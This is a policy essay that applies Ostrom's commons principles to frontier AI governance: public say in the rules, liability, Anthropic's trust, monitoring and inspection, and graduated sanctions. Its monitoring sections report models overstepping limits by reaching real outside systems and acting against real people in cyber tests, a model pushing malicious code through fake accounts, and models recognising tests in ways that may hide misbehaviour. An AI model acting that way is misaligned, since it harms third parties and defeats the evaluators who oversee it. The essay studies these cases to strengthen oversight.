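Institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics learned by doing over decades. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argued that this is undesirable or infeasible for AI institutions because AI emergencies are more severe and leave less time to respond. Mengesha proposed a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. Comparing the plans and holding drills could reveal, for example, that two organisations each expected the other to shut down a data centre, but drills cannot show whether the registry covers the right emergencies.

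Regulators can also try to keep early failures small by letting a developer release a model to only a few users at first, with little access to outside systems, and allowing more only after close observation. Mistakes would then be more like a bad season in Nepal, which farmers could survive and learn from. This would not help if the model were already dangerous inside the company. Somebody would also have to set the length of each stage without the evidence to calculate it. Developers would bear the financial cost of the delay, but other people would bear most of the harm if the delay were too short.

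## What say do people at risk have in the rules?

Deciding how long a developer should test a model on a few users before releasing it widely partly means weighing the developer's money against other people's safety, so it matters who decides. Ostrom's third principle is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. She used the term "collective-choice rules" for the rules that determine who can take part. In frontier AI, developers still write many of the everyday rules themselves. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework but lets them choose most of the thresholds in it.

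### Why it helped irrigators to make their own rules

A farmer who voted to let everyone take more water would find less in the canal when his own turn came. He also knew from experience how a rule worked, and he was more likely to follow one he had helped make. In the local cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, communities succeeded much more often where users had a say. According to the Cosmos Institute's essay on decentralised AI governance, *When Decentralization Fails*, the most important feature of successful commons is that the people who govern them also use the resource and bear the consequences.

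A few thousand engineers know how frontier AI models behave, but eight billion people would suffer if one caused a catastrophe. Developers could use their knowledge to write the rules, but they have little reason to make them strict. The public has more reason to want strict rules but doesn't know enough about the models to write them well.

### Unjust, or too lax?

Leaving the people at risk out of rule-making may be unjust, because it exposes them to a risk of death without asking them, and it may also produce rules that are too lax. Either claim can be true without the other. A dictator could impose strict rules on developers without consulting anybody, which would be unjust but fairly safe. A public that wanted cheap AI could vote for lax rules after a fair debate.

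The earlier example of five developers shows how excluding people at risk can make rules lax. Halving one developer's risk was worth $480 billion a year to the world. A group that considers only its own interests will reject the necessary precautions unless they cost less than its share of that benefit. The table assumes that Americans would bear a quarter of the loss, roughly their share of the world economy.

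| Who decides | Share of the loss | Most they would pay each year to halve one developer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| That developer | 1% | $4.8 billion |
| All five developers together | 5% | $24 billion |
| A government acting for all Americans | 25% | $120 billion |
| Everyone alive | 100% | $480 billion |

The American government would accept precautions that cost $50 billion, while the developers would reject them. The government would reject precautions that cost $200 billion, although the world as a whole would gain from them. But if we counted everybody's loss equally, Americans would bear only about 4% of the total, and their government would reject even the $50 billion precautions.

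People can also choose rules that are too strict. A group that bore all the risk but paid nothing for the precautions would have others spend $600 billion to gain $480 billion for itself. The irrigators had reason to avoid both mistakes, because the same farmers who would suffer from a shortage also had to give up water. Anyone who speaks for the public on AI therefore has to consider both the lives at risk and what people lose when a useful medicine arrives late.

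### Who is left out?

Americans can vote for the governments that regulate most of the leading developers. China also has advanced developers, but its citizens cannot vote their government out.

People in countries without a frontier developer have even less influence. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and being at risk gives none of them a vote in Washington or Sacramento. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and countries that use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. They also think great powers may supply some safety through standards that mainly serve their own interests. Those standards could still protect Nigerians, but only where their interests coincide with those of the powers. The European Union has more influence because it can set conditions for selling models to about 450 million people, a larger market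 than most other places can offer.

Future people cannot vote, bargain or sue. They share our interest in avoiding extinction, so rules that protect us will also protect them to some extent. But our interests differ over speed. Someone who is ill today might accept some risk of catastrophe to get a cure five years sooner, while a person born in 2100 would have the cure either way, so would gain almost nothing from the hurry. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can review public bodies' decisions, though not veto them. A similar official for AI might at least make decision-makers state their assumptions about people not yet born.

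### What do Americans think of the pace?

Excluding the public might be unjust and might also make the rules laxer, since evidence from the United States suggests that most people want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both parties' supporters chose "too fast", at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

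About 8 in 10 also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

These answers support the claim that the public would choose stricter rules than developers do, but they don't show how much stricter. People may want slower development because they fear for their jobs. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver who was mainly worried about self-driving trucks. Respondents also give up nothing by answering "too fast", and they might answer differently if the question mentioned a drawback of slower development.

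The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. His company continued to build frontier models. Someone could reasonably do so believing that a careful developer lowers the risk from careless ones, but people who never agreed to take the risk may disagree. A useful poll would describe a specific risk, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, and the benefits people would give up to reduce it. Even then the answers might be unstable, because most of us have little practice comparing very small chances of very large disasters.

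### Should everyone affected have a say?

According to the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This goes further than Ostrom did, since the successful communities she studied gave a say to the users of a resource. She chose cases in which those users could not do major harm to outsiders.

We cannot list the people a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who takes part. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should therefore have a say. This would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything, which seems absurd for a town's parking rules but much less so for a worldwide catastrophe, because everybody is exposed to it.

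Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle anyone to a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects each of them, but they do not get to vote on it. The example is convincing because she has a right to refuse them. It is much harder to believe that a company has a right to expose strangers to a serious risk of death. People impose small risks on one another without permission, for instance by driving, so the disagreement is about how large a risk must be before it requires the consent of others.

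Voters can decide how much risk to accept while leaving estimates of that risk to experts. Many engineers would object that the public doesn't understand AI, and most people cannot judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of viruses was a good one. This is a strong reason to have experts estimate the risk. But knowing how to train a model does not help anyone decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is worth a faster cure for cancer.

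Another reply is that governments already represent their publics, as they do when they regulate medicines. This is largely right for citizens of democracies, and it means nobody needs to organise a world vote. But it doesn't help Nigerians, whose government has no authority over the developers.

A few people may also take over a process meant for everyone. According to the Cosmos Institute, those who attend participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and people who organise participation for a living. It would rather rely on existing institutions with relevant knowledge. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and a malpractice insurer could charge them more. These institutions can improve how people use finished models, but they would have no role if a model escaped from its developer's own computers. The Cosmos Institute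 accepts that thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities need some coordination by states.

### Elections, laws and citizens' assemblies

Legislation is the nearest equivalent to the irrigators' meetings. It can bind every developer in a country before anyone suffers harm, and a later legislature can correct it. In the United States, Congress had not regulated AI by November 2026, and President Trump had encouraged developers to police themselves, though he had also been somewhat open to guardrails. The Democrats then won back control of Congress in the midterm elections. Swenson reports that they were stressing the need to regulate AI. Trump can still veto their bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

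An election is also a crude way to express a view on AI rules, because people vote on prices, immigration and much else at the same time and can't vote on AI rules separately. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. The November result therefore gives Congress an opportunity to regulate but little guidance on how strict to be.

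Citizens' assemblies could provide some of that guidance. Organisers choose members at random, rather than relying on whoever turns up, and give them time to question experts. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", but the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk is acceptable, which needs judgement more than technical skill. It would have real influence only if a legislature had agreed beforehand to vote on its answer.

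### Can people at risk go to court?

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to order the companies to stop developing more advanced models. In their complaint, the nonprofits argue that no industry has the right to regulate itself when its products are so dangerous, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

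The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on these claims by 13 November.

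Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to show that they have lost money or property, so being in danger is not enough to bring such a case. Swenson explains that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The rule may therefore allow an organisation to sue because of its staff costs but exclude a person in Lagos who fears for her life.

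A court order could stop all the defendants at once, which a boycott or a protest is unlikely to do, but it would not bind developers in China. A judge would have to work with laws that legislators did not write for this purpose, and a ban on development is a poor substitute for a rule about how much testing is enough. Courts can also help people who oppose a slowdown. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that several of the same companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. State governments have brought their own cases, including one in which Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

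### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability gives people at risk influence even if nobody consults them. If a developer must pay for the damage it does, it has a reason to consider the people who would suffer. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to others. Full liability turns a risk that costs the developer nothing into one that costs it an average of $1 billion a year, so halving the risk would save it $500 million a year.

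This stops working for the largest disasters. In the five-developer example, a catastrophe destroys $100 trillion of value, including everything the developer owns, so a court, if any still existed, could take nothing more from it. Compulsory insurance would not solve the problem, because a fair premium for a 1% yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss is $1 trillion a year, the developer's entire value, and no insurer could pay the claim. Insurance is more promising for smaller disasters, because insurers have a reason to inspect developers and charge less to those that take good precautions. But insurers would have to set premiums with very little experience of such losses.

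The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, while damages that included the larger risk would be about $1 billion. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one could put it out of business. But a court would need some basis for choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in a million, and that choice would change the extra damages a thousandfold.

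### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to represent the public inside the company. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to help it do this. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the company's board.

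The Trust has real power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust had chosen both members of the board's safety and risk committee as of October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Public shareholders have far less influence. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If investors demanded a rushed release, directors could refuse without fearing that those investors would vote them out.

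But the people at risk have no power over the Trust. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may do the job well, but nobody outside can dismiss them, whereas Valencia's farmers could vote out a syndic. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests, so people whom Anthropic endangers cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider them.

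The Trust's power also has limits inside the company. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thought it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. A board vacancy can also weaken the Trust's influence. In early October, the Trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

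Even a trust that worked perfectly could not set the pace of the whole industry. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not adopt most of its proposals for slowing development unless its competitors do too. The trustees could choose more cautious directors, but those directors would face the same competition.

### What is the least that would work?

The minimum that could restore Ostrom's mechanism seems to be an agency whose permission developers need before taking the most dangerous steps, such as training or releasing a model above a set level of risk. Punishing developers afterwards is not enough when the harm may be irreversible. The agency would also need the right to see the developers' evidence, so that its staff know what they are permitting. The people at risk would not need a vote on every safety test.

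Elected representatives should set the acceptable level of risk, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and should be able to dismiss the agency's head. The engineers would then inform decisions made by people who answer to the public, which bears the risk and also loses out when useful products are delayed. The public would still be less closely connected to the rules than the irrigators were, since a voter learns much less about a model than a farmer learns about his canal.

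An American agency of this kind would still leave out most of the world. In the example, it would reject precautions that cost $200 billion because Americans would gain only $120 billion from them. People elsewhere would gain $360 billion, so their governments could cover the $80 billion shortfall if the countries could agree. The rules would then be strict enough, but Nigerians would be paying American companies not to endanger them, which many people would consider unjust.

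## Can anyone observe what developers do and what their models can do?

An agency that licenses a developer's riskiest steps, or a foreign government that helps pay for precautions, has to know whether the developer is keeping its agreement. Farmers in Valencia could monitor each other with almost no effort, because the next farmer in line was already waiting by the canal and stood to lose water if his neighbour cheated.

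Monitoring frontier AI involves observing how developers behave, what their models can do and are inclined to do, and how much risk all developers create together. A farmer who shares an irrigation system could check rough equivalents of all three on one walk, by looking at his neighbour's gate, the flow through it and the level of the river. It is harder to check whether an AI developer runs the tests it promised and guards its models' weights, because this happens on its own computers, among people who have signed confidentiality agreements. People learn of a model's abilities only when somebody tests for them or stumbles on them, so even the engineers who trained it don't know everything it can do, and no instrument measures the total risk from all developers.

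### Who looks, and how much can they see?

Developers do most of the monitoring themselves. They test each new model and publish the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies the release. These reports can include unfavourable findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish.

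A company can miss incidents in its own records even when it searches for them. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The seven-month delay matters because slow detection lets a cheat keep the gains for longer, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

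Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and its model Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Six people reading one transcript a minute would have needed almost 13 years to review the flagged transcripts. Monitoring at this scale therefore depends on AI models that may share the faults of the models they check.

METR has unusually deep access to Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said the company had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic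 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests leading models before and after release, but it relies on developers' cooperation. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that it does not want to impose requirements on them. Unlike checking a sluice gate on a shared irrigation system, testing these models can put outsiders at risk. During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took action against real people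 who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that METR and the British institute lack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine developers that refuse. Its authority covers models on the European market, wherever their developers are based.

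Employees can see things that outsiders would not know to ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 does not protect an engineer on another team, though more general whistleblower laws may. In the European Union, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, and whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

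These protections matter because developers can otherwise easily silence people. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

### What must developers report?

Under SB 53's 15-day rule, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

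Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to tell the AI Office about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Most leading Western developers signed the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. The code requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if it has hurt nobody, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Since a thief could do most of the damage later, the European rule gives a much more useful warning.

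All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so none could have required Anthropic to report its January incident before it found the transcripts in August. The public also learns little from the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, though from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

### Tests that become too easy

METR describes a model's ability by its "time horizon". If a model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, its horizon is five hours. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models soon began to complete nearly all of them. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence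 interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test suite had too few very long tasks to separate models at that level. It could hardly distinguish a model that could do less than a day's work from one that could do more than a week's.

METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, three more doublings would bring the horizon to 216 hours in less than 11 months. METR would then have to pay for more than five weeks' work to time one person on one task of that length, and it needs many people and many tasks. Testers may therefore fall behind simply because people take so long to complete the tasks.

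The time horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a regulator who treated every tenfold increase as equally alarming would misread the trend.

Progress is also hard to measure because many important tasks, such as choosing a promising research direction, have no answer that a computer can check. METR has added some tasks that require judgement, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Progress is therefore easiest to measure in coding and mathematics, which are only part of what would make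 a model dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

In Valencia a neighbour was nearly always watching, so it mattered little if a farmer behaved better when watched. A test covers only a small part of a model's use, so it is informative only if the model behaves much the same way elsewhere. In one pre-release test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's findings.

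A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, and a model that behaves well whether or not it thinks it is being tested gives no cause for worry. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount good results.

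Evaluators might have to discount clean test results heavily if a model can suspect it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it will misbehave in only 2% of all runs and have a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. If it never suspected a test, that chance would be practically zero.

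This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement. Anthropic and the UK institute both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the models were better trained or recognised the test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in the institute's own tests, in which Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believed nothing was real.

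The institute expects monitoring to get harder. In May 2026, drawing on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

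### Models that only the company uses

A developer may use a new model internally before releasing it, often with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. A rule that applies only at release comes too late if a spy steals the model or the model damages the company's security before then. The UK institute now thinks risks are emerging earlier, during development.

The law covers this period unevenly. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some developers go further than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews models before internal use and monitors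 them afterwards.

METR has examined whether these models are speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold: Anthropic crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra, who did not work on the study, concluded from METR's findings that the company already had.

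METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since a faster race would add to the danger, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important evidence.

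### How dangerous is the whole industry?

Inspectors who knew everything about one developer would still know little about the total risk. In the five-developer example, suppose they know that one developer's risk is exactly 1% a year, but know only that each of the other four has a risk between 0.1% and 10%. The total could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 35% a year.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. This may be the closest anyone has come to measuring the shared risk itself, but the method barely exists. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove.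 Cotra therefore wants investigators to focus on producing new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe.

### Whom do the monitors answer to?

In the local cases, 28 communities had monitors who answered to the resource's users, and 27 of those communities succeeded. But frontier AI's monitors, like the Rhine's, should answer mainly to the outsiders who bear the harm.

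| Monitor | Who pays | Who appoints it or can end its work | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own testers | The developer | The developer | Reports that the developer writes |
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly donors | METR chooses its staff; Anthropic can end their access | METR's reports, with redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The British government; developers can stop cooperating | Selected findings |
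| EU AI Office | European taxpayers | The European Commission; developers cannot lawfully refuse | Some summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Their employer | Their employer, within legal limits | What they or officials disclose |

Anthropic has compared METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

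Gyges is right that the evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss. The claim that they depend too much on the developers is less convincing, because METR publicly suggested that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold, and a compliant evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that. Still, the present evaluators' good conduct does not protect the public if a company later chooses more compliant ones.

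Cotra points out that if the evidence were published, outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the company. Those scientists would suffer from a catastrophe and would gain much less than a company's employees from moving fast, so their position is closer to that of the waiting farmer. Where publication would help competitors or criminals, a public body could see the full evidence instead. A law could also let that body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no developer could escape scrutiny by dismissing its evaluators.

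### Could rival states check on each other?

A regulator in Washington could monitor American developers, but China would not trust its findings, and the United States would not trust a Chinese regulator's. Arms control offers some encouragement. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant. But the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it for years with a large secret programme. Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles. A trained model is harder to track because it fits on a few hard drives and somebody can copy it while leaving the original in place.

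Satellites can help find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, but they cannot show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training to check the developer's records.

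Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Each chip picked at random has a 1% chance of having taken part, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one that did. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, the same sample has only a 26% chance of finding it, and inspectors need to sample almost 3,000 chips to reach 95%. So as training needs fewer chips, inspection gets harder and thresholds go out of date. Sampling declared chips also cannot find a run on chips the country never declared.

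Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic was unwilling to let its competitors read some of what METR saw, and governments would be even more reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors to their best data centres. A device attached to the chips might protect secrets by reporting only whether a run had stayed within the agreed limits, but each state would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They warned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

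Even if chip inspections worked, they would not show how carefully a developer had tested its model or what the model could do. A first agreement between rivals would probably work best if it limited something inspectors can count, such as the chips in declared data centres, even though the number of chips is a poor measure of danger.

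## Do graduated sanctions work when one breach could be catastrophic?

Inspectors who count chips may show rival states that one of them has broken an agreement, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, calls for small penalties at first, and in Castellón fines of a few pennies were enough. But an AI developer might save hundreds of millions of dollars by skipping a safeguard, and its first serious breach could cause irreversible harm.

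### Why small fines worked for irrigators

A small fine corrected a farmer who had broken a rule by mistake or in desperation, and it reassured the others that officials caught cheats. It also kept him in the group, which needed his labour on the canals. A banished farmer would have had little to lose by stealing water at night. The fine could be smaller than the value of the stolen water because it was not the main reason most farmers were honest.

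Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested how much promises and penalties each contribute to cooperation. Participants played in groups of eight, and each received tokens every round (25 in the main version). They could put the tokens in a private fund with a fixed return or in a shared fund whose return per token fell as the group put in more. If everyone put in too much, most of the shared profit disappeared, as it does when too many boats fish the same water. Some groups could talk, and in others participants could pay a fee to fine someone else a larger amount. The table shows the average profit from the shared fund as a percentage of the most the group could have earned.

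| What the group could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then reject fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, fines reduced overuse, but the fees and fines cost more than the group gained, and some people seem to have fined others out of revenge. The groups that talked and chose to have fines did best, breaking their agreements in 4% of decisions, compared with 42% in the groups that talked and rejected fines. Only a few groups had this choice, though, and those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

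Later work mostly agrees. Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that researchers have replicated the effects of communication and costly penalties in several kinds of laboratory dilemma. Ostrom took part in further experiments in which communication did more good than penalties, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

These results are a reason to let developers help design the penalties they will face. But the participants bore all the losses from overuse, whereas developers would not bear all the losses from a breach, so developers who set their own penalties would probably make them too light. A breach in the laboratory also cost the group only part of one round's profit, and another round usually followed.

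### The enforcement pyramid

Company regulation has a version of graduated sanctions. In *Responsive regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that an inspector begin with persuasion and, if the company does not improve, move up through a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of its licence and finally revocation. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. If the company starts to cooperate, the inspector moves back down.

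The lesser penalties in an enforcement pyramid make the most severe one credible. An inspector whose only power is to close a factory will hardly ever use it, and the managers know this. With smaller penalties available, the inspector can respond to every breach, and a company that keeps resisting can see that it is heading for closure. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite cites a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime as part of the evidence that the approach works.

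*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that enforcement in the model always starts at the lowest level. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, objected that this may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels. The objection is clearly right when a developer has lost control of a dangerous AI model, but less clearly so when one has filed a report late, and most breaches will be closer to the late report.

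### A ladder for frontier AI

Public criticism is the mildest sanction. Nonprofits already rate developers' safety practices, which is cheap and needs no legal power. A bad rating could hurt a company that wants to recruit scarce engineers or sell to cautious businesses, but a company with the best available models can easily ignore it.

Customers can also sanction developers by cancelling contracts. A government that buys AI for its hospitals and tax offices could refuse to deal with developers that skip safety tests, and could do so faster than a court could hear a case. However, the customer loses the use of the model, so it has a reason to be lenient. A government could also use this threat to make a developer remove safeguards that officials find inconvenient.

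Fines come next, followed by court orders. A judge can tell a company to change how it tests its models and punish its managers if they disobey. An order can therefore work on a company that would simply pay a fine. But the judge needs enough technical advice to write an order that prevents the danger.

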